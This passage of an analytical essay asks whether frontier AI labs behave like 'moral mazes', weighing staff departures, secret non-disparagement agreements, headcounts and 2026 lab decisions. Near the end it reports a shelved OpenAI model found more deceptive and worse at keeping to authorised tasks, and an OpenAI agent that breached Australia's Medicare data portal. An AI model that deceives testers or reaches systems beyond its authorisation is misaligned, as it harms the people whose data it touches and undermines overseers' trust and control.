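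Piper had written that the other leading labs had no similar policies. But in July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disclosed that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements that the signers had to keep secret. These were part of severance agreements, and nobody has reported that Anthropic threatened to cancel equity staff had already earned. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. He said people were free to disclose that they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Habryka objected that the agreements had been perfectly clear in forbidding disclosure. Neel Nanda confirmed that his own agreement explicitly barred him from discussing it, and said Anthropic had since released him.

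So two labs under different chief executives had paid for people's silence and hidden that they had done so. Altman's character can't explain the practice at Anthropic, though it may explain why OpenAI's version was harsher. A company that was a moral maze would care about appearances in this way, but so would any company with cautious lawyers and a reputation to protect.

### Competing explanations

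Mowshowitz finds the departures more convincing than words alone, because these people would hardly have given up influence, colleagues and sometimes money unless they believed that something was badly wrong. He makes this argument without mentioning mazes. Salib adds that for someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on preventing it, so leaving meant abandoning the most important work they could do.

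The strength of the signal depends on the person. Kokotajlo's decision was plainly expensive. Aschenbrenner and Izmailov sent no signal, since OpenAI fired them. Sutskever gave up a great deal, but Mowshowitz quotes a reader who observed that he could raise money for any project he liked and would have more freedom outside OpenAI. Even a strong signal shows that the people who left were sincere, but not whether a moral maze, a leader or a budget drove them out.

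Sigal Samuel of Vox gave a more personal explanation, writing that safety-minded staff had lost faith in Altman. An anonymous source described trust "collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes". This account fits what Sutskever and Murati later said under oath, but it fits Leike's statement less well. Leike complained about priorities and resources, and he could have made the same complaints under an honest chief executive who wanted to ship products.

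Arthur Breitman, another commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the most likely cause was an ordinary shift in culture and priorities that left some teams without staff or chips. He had low confidence in this, but thought it close to the best guess an outsider could make. His explanation is also the closest to what Leike wrote. Salib considers a related possibility, that OpenAI had simply closed an obsolete division whose heads were trying to stay relevant. He rejects it because Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable. That is a good answer to the charge of self-interest, but it doesn't address Breitman's version, in which the work still mattered to the people doing it but the company had given other things higher priority.

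Some people were glad to see the team go because they thought its research was misconceived. One, who posts as Gallabytes, called "superalignment" a terrible way to think about controlling neural networks and was happy for the resources to go elsewhere. Mowshowitz also said, on Cognitive Revolution, that Leike's first approach definitely wouldn't work, but he wanted OpenAI to fund it anyway because a team that tests its ideas seriously finds out which ones fail. If OpenAI's executives had privately reached Gallabytes's conclusion, that would explain the refusals of compute but not Leike's wider complaint, which covered security and monitoring as well as his own research.

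A forum comment explicitly applies the maze theory to OpenAI. According to the commenter, Mowshowitz's series predicts that staff there can mention the risk of extinction, but that anyone whose concern is earnest enough to interfere with corporate goals will be sidelined. The refusals of compute and Sutskever's absence after the crisis fit this prediction. But almost any company sidelines people who obstruct its goals, whether or not it is a maze. The commenter also distrusts Altman personally, so the comment mixes the maze theory with the explanation based on one leader.

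Kokotajlo's comments fit the maze argument better, though he doesn't use the term. He told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. He also thought incentives and the majority's opinion shaped what counted as a reasonable view inside the company. This is close to Mowshowitz's account of how organisations lose touch with the truth. But Kokotajlo was describing what OpenAI told the public, so his comments don't provide the evidence the maze argument requires about how its managers spoke to one another.

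### How far the departures should move a reader

A simple calculation shows how much the departures can help a reader choose among three explanations: OpenAI is a moral maze, its trouble comes from one leader, or it changed its priorities in the ordinary way. Suppose that exactly one is true and that the reader starts out thinking them equally likely. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that departures like those of 2024 had a probability of 0.6 in a maze, 0.6 under a leader whom staff distrust, and 0.2 after an ordinary change of priorities.

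Because the three explanations start out equally likely, the reader can update their chances by dividing each of the three probabilities by their sum, 1.4. A maze and a single bad leader each rise from 33% to about 43% (0.6/1.4), and ordinary priorities fall from 33% to 14%. The departures are evidence against ordinary priorities because they are three times as probable under either alternative. They don't help distinguish a maze from a bad leader, because they are equally probable under both. Someone who began by thinking a bad leader twice as likely as a maze should still think so afterwards.

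The result depends heavily on the 0.2, which is based on the assumption that the budget change was routine and that most specialists would complain but move to another team. If the change came from intense commercial pressure, a reader might reasonably raise that probability of the departures to 0.6 as well, and the probability of each of the three explanations would stay at one third.

The seven departures were not independent. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike, and on Cognitive Revolution he described a cascade in which each departure further reduces trust in the company among those who remain. It would therefore also be a mistake to multiply the ratio of 3 once for each person who left, which would give 2,187 and make the case against ordinary priorities seem conclusive. Kokotajlo's figure of 14 can't be added to the seven either, since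 the two counts include some of the same people.

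## Looking for evidence against the argument: company size, insider accounts and costly decisions

Mowshowitz's theory depends on layers of middle managers, so a lab with too few layers couldn't be a maze, even if it were badly run. The labs' size is therefore a sensible place to start looking for evidence against the argument.

### How many layers the labs have

One reader of Arnold's essay had spent about ten years at a company that grew from 3,000 to 10,000 people. He guessed that the number of management layers there was roughly the base-7 logarithm of the headcount. If every manager has seven reports, this is about the number of reporting steps from the chief executive to an ordinary employee. By this formula, a company of 1,000 has about 3.5 steps and a company of 3,000 about 4.1. Tripling the staff adds little more than half a step because each full step takes a sevenfold increase.

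The Information reported that OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300 in late 2023. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) says OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 employees in about a year. Tetley (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Estimates for Anthropic vary from around 3,000 in May 2026, according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, to 4,000 in July, according to TrueUp, which tracks technology companies.

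| Lab and date | Staff | Reporting steps, at seven reports each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, late 2023 | 300 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI, late 2023 | 770 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI, mid-2025 | 3,000 | 4.1 |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | 3,000 to 4,000 | 4.1 to 4.3 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 4,500 | 4.3 |
| OpenAI, planned for end of 2026 | 8,000 | 4.6 |

Google DeepMind doesn't fit in this table, because it belongs to a company with well over 100,000 employees and has managers above its chief executive.

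Readers of Mowshowitz's series have compared such numbers with the 25 levels they attribute to one of Jackall's companies. Those can't all be reporting layers. One reader calculated that 25 layers would require about 33 million people (2 to the power of 25), even if every manager had only two reports. Another had never worked under a reporting chain longer than eight. Most of the 25 levels must be pay grades or job titles.

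Grades still matter to the theory because people can compete for them, but a grade doesn't put another person between a warning and the chief executive. The labs may also have fewer grades than older companies. TrueUp lists Jelani Nelson, a well-known computer scientist, as joining Anthropic with the plain title "Member of Technical Staff". One hire is weak evidence, though, and people who can't compete for titles may compete for computing power instead.

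Any estimate of how many layers a maze needs is a guess. Arnold's essay says the trouble becomes serious at three layers of middle managers. If each manager has seven reports, a company has three full layers when it reaches 2,801 people (1 + 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401). OpenAI passed that number by the middle of 2025, and Anthropic probably passed it about a year later. The extra half-step was small, but it probably took both labs past Arnold's threshold.

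A comment on Mowshowitz's series sets a stricter condition, that there be two layers of managers both above and below the people whose judgement goes wrong. Those five layers would take about 137,000 people if each manager had seven reports, but only about 5,500 if each had four, and OpenAI would pass 5,500 as it grows to 8,000 people. The answer depends on how many reports each manager has, which outsiders don't know. The arithmetic makes it unlikely that either lab resembles the deepest hierarchies Jackall's readers have in mind, but it doesn't rule out the milder problem that Arnold describes.

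The speed of growth may matter more than the depth of the hierarchy. If OpenAI reaches 8,000 employees, at least 44% of them will have joined since March. TrueUp estimates that Anthropic grew by 171% in a year, which implies that more than 60% of its staff have been there for less than a year. That leaves few long-serving employees to pass on the bad habits that worry Arnold. But selection through promotion also takes time, and managers who arrived last spring have hardly begun to choose their successors.

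### What people in technology firms report

None of Mowshowitz's direct examples came from technology companies, so accounts by people who work in them are useful. Gordon Seidoh Worley, a senior engineer at a growing startup in the San Francisco Bay Area, wrote that he mostly doesn't see mazes there. He had seen or heard of a few beginning to form, and the company had moved the people responsible into other roles. He thinks this is because one person's work can decide whether a startup makes its owners rich or fails, so colleagues won't tolerate someone who contributes nothing. He found somewhat more of the problem at established technology companies, but thought that engineers there would leave if it got too bad.

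Worley does describe something milder. To get a worthwhile project approved, he looks for a story about it that suits the company's processes. He might want the project because the software will need to handle more users in 18 months, but he argues for it by saying, truthfully, that it will improve a business metric or help someone win promotion. This could still harm a safety team, whose best argument for a project may be that nothing bad will happen if it succeeds.

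One person replied that Worley was looking in the wrong place. They argued that startups are small and flexible, and people can see what their colleagues are doing. Mazes appear after a company has grown and lost those qualities, when compromises that once served the business become how things work. The same person later pointed out that Facebook had under 5,000 employees a decade earlier, and suggested that mazes take years to develop. The objection is fair, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the labs today. If OpenAI looks healthy at 4,500 people, someone who believes the maze argument can say that it hasn't had time to go wrong.

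Google has had time to become a maze, and people who have worked there disagree about whether it has. A former middle manager wrote that coaching your staff makes the team more productive but doesn't advance your career, because people a level up can't tell that you caused the improvement. To rise, you have to spend your time on whatever gets senior people's attention. The manager added that company rules restrict middle managers more than the people above or below them, which makes the job much less enjoyable and leaves it to those who mainly want to climb. This account is close to Mowshowitz's mechanism. But a senior engineer at Google replied to Arnold that the work which earned his team promotions was valuable. Both could be right, since an engineer's results are easier to see than a manager's. Another engineer, at a very large technology company, said that groups of 50 people within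 one division could have quite different cultures, and that competent engineers tend to move to the better ones.

The man whose company grew to 10,000 people saw little scheming. In his experience, most managers did reasonable things because playing politics was too much work. But sometimes helping the business meant a personal loss for a manager, who didn't want to take it. The managers who kept patching the coke battery were in the same position, and they didn't need to be ruthless to act as they did.

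Mowshowitz's readers also disagree about whether competition between companies removes mazes. One argued that mazes can't survive it, and that Google and Microsoft can be mazes only because patents and copyright protect them. Another compared careerists to parasites. Competition among host animals doesn't get rid of parasites, particularly if all the hosts have them, and careerists can take a good share of a company's profits without pushing it into a loss. The second reader seems closer to the truth about AI labs, which compete fiercely for customers but also have a great deal of investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, which would pay for a lot of waste. A bad product also hurts a company against its competitors much sooner than a neglected risk does.

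### An engineer's account of OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer and former startup founder, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped build Codex, its coding assistant. He published a long account of the company in July 2025. When he left, he had been there longer than about 70% of the staff.

The OpenAI he describes is disorderly, but in a different way from Jackall's companies. When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, he heard that there wasn't one. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* quotes him as saying that small groups started projects "without asking permission" and that others joined if the work looked promising. Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before the company chose to launch one, and the team then built the product in seven weeks. By contrast, Arnold and his rival at Spotify never settled on one of their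 two tools. OpenAI's ability to drop the spare prototypes and ship one shows that it was at least still paying attention to its product.

Some of French-Owen's account is less reassuring. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside*, quotes him as saying that nearly everyone in leadership had a drastically different job from the one they had two or three years before. Jackall's managers avoided blame for their mistakes by changing jobs that quickly. French-Owen doesn't accuse anyone of this, but it would be easy in a company where reporting structures keep breaking. He also says he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it internally.

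He wrote that safety is "actually more of a thing than you might guess" from reading Mowshowitz or LessWrong. He said many people were building safety systems and most of their work went unpublished. They concentrated on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with making biological weapons. Fewer worked on the possibility that an AI might seek power or rapidly improve itself. His account corrects the impression that nobody at OpenAI cares about safety, but it is a weaker reply to people like Leike, who were worried about the risks that got less attention.

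An alignment researcher at OpenAI, discussing French-Owen's post, said that the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks but doesn't do much of it. He had never met resistance to publishing his own work, though a former colleague had on several projects. He also expected to get fewer promotions and less respect for doing the alignment work he thinks most important, because OpenAI rewards people for putting things into its products. This is some of the best evidence of selection at any lab. But the selection favours people who ship products that work, whereas in a moral maze the rewards would go to people who only look productive.

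French-Owen was one engineer on a successful project and stayed for 13 months. He was a former founder who could start work without permission, so he may have had little to do with middle managers. One reader of his post remarked that criticising an employer in public can only damage a career, so people in his position tend to leave out the worst. His account is good evidence of how OpenAI built software in 2025, but much weaker evidence of how a warning reached Altman.

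### Ruthenis's prediction

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, proposes a test based on what labs do. He predicts that a lab will hire safety researchers, fund their projects and publish careful policies, but will bend or drop any of these that seriously conflicts with its power or its ability to build stronger models. He thinks many of the staff sincerely want to do good and find reasons why each new compromise is the responsible choice, while those who can't find such reasons leave or lose their jobs. His examples include the Superalignment team's missing compute and the departures from OpenAI.

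Ruthenis's account differs from the maze theory in that it doesn't require middle managers and would apply to a lab of 50 people. If he is right, though, it hardly matters to safety whether the labs are mazes, because they will fail in much the same way regardless.

An alignment researcher at a lab replied that a lab's sacrifices for safety should be measured by what the people who build models care about most, which he said is time. He argued that they will grumble and hand over 5% of their computing power, but they hate it when a safety review delays a release, so a safety team can get a lot done as long as it doesn't slow them down. A critic responded that this concedes Ruthenis's point, since safety work that never delays anything serves mainly to protect the company's reputation. The critic goes too far, because research done with 5% of a lab's computing power could be valuable even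 if it never delayed a launch. Still, the exchange suggests looking for a lab that accepts delays for the sake of safety.

Ruthenis's prediction is hard to refute. If a lab makes a sacrifice that later improves its reputation, he can say that the lab benefited overall. He even counts the case in which a lab stands firm and the government destroys it as consistent with his prediction, since a destroyed lab is no longer a frontier lab. To his credit, he named in advance some outcomes in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that would change his mind.

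### What the labs did in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept any lawful military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors.

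Ruthenis expected Anthropic to give in, be forced to comply or be destroyed. He said he would think better of the company if it lost the partnership at great cost and remained a frontier lab. That is close to what happened, as Anthropic was still a leading lab when it filed to sell shares to the public in October. Whether the cost was great is debatable. The contract was worth up to $200 million, just over 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter. But Anthropic couldn't have known in February how much business it would lose because of the label, and the fair way to judge the decision is by the risk it took then. OpenAI benefited, soon reaching its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic probably benefited too, in goodwill and in showing that it wouldn't simply do what the government told it to, which one of Ruthenis's readers thought was the real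 motive.

A manager in one of Jackall's companies would hardly have defied the most powerful customer in the country, because he would have taken the blame if it went badly. Anthropic's founders were in a different position. According to Anthropic's *S-1*, its share filing, the seven will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although a separate trust will elect a majority of the directors. The refusal is good evidence that the people at the top will accept a serious risk, but it isn't much evidence about the layers below them, because founders may be an exception to the theory.

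OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about the layers below. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In a moral maze, somebody between the testers and the executives would have had good reason to soften these results, but the findings that reached the executives were still strong enough to stop the release.

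OpenAI gave up time, which the alignment researcher thought labs most hate to lose, but not much of it, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. Avoiding a worse model benefited OpenAI as well as its customers, because businesses don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Ruthenis could fairly say that the decision served both safety and profit. A well-run company with no special concern for safety might have done the same, but a moral maze probably wouldn't have, so the case is stronger evidence against the maze argument than against his prediction.

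The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In Jackall's companies a subordinate doesn't contradict his boss in public, so the number of signers is some evidence against the argument. But signing with many others is less risky than speaking out alone, and it isn't clear that the signers were contradicting their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Altman was among those who backed him. Even if every signer had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have been at most about 15% of the two companies' staff.

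The letter also required no sacrifice from the labs, because it asked governments to act. A slowdown that applied to everyone would leave each lab in about the same position relative to its rivals, and would benefit the public if it reduced the danger. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants the rest of the pacing plan to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks that the share filing downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The risk that a less careful rival might take the lead is a respectable reason for not slowing down alone, but it is also the kind of reason that Ruthenis predicts a lab will find.

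OpenAI's conduct towards Australia fits his prediction better than anything else here. In June 2026, one of its AI agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Telling the government promptly would have embarrassed OpenAI somewhat and perhaps led to an investigation. The delay postponed both, and in the meantime Australians had no chance to check what had happened to their data.

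A moral maze might well have behaved this way, since nobody in one wants to report a breach. So might a company whose lawyers advised it to say nothing until it was sure of the facts, or one whose chief executive preferred to keep the matter quiet. The date on which OpenAI's executives learned of the breach would separate these explanations. If they knew in June, they chose to wait, and middle managers had little to do with the delay. If the report took all summer to move up through the company, that would be the clearest sign yet of a maze at a frontier lab.
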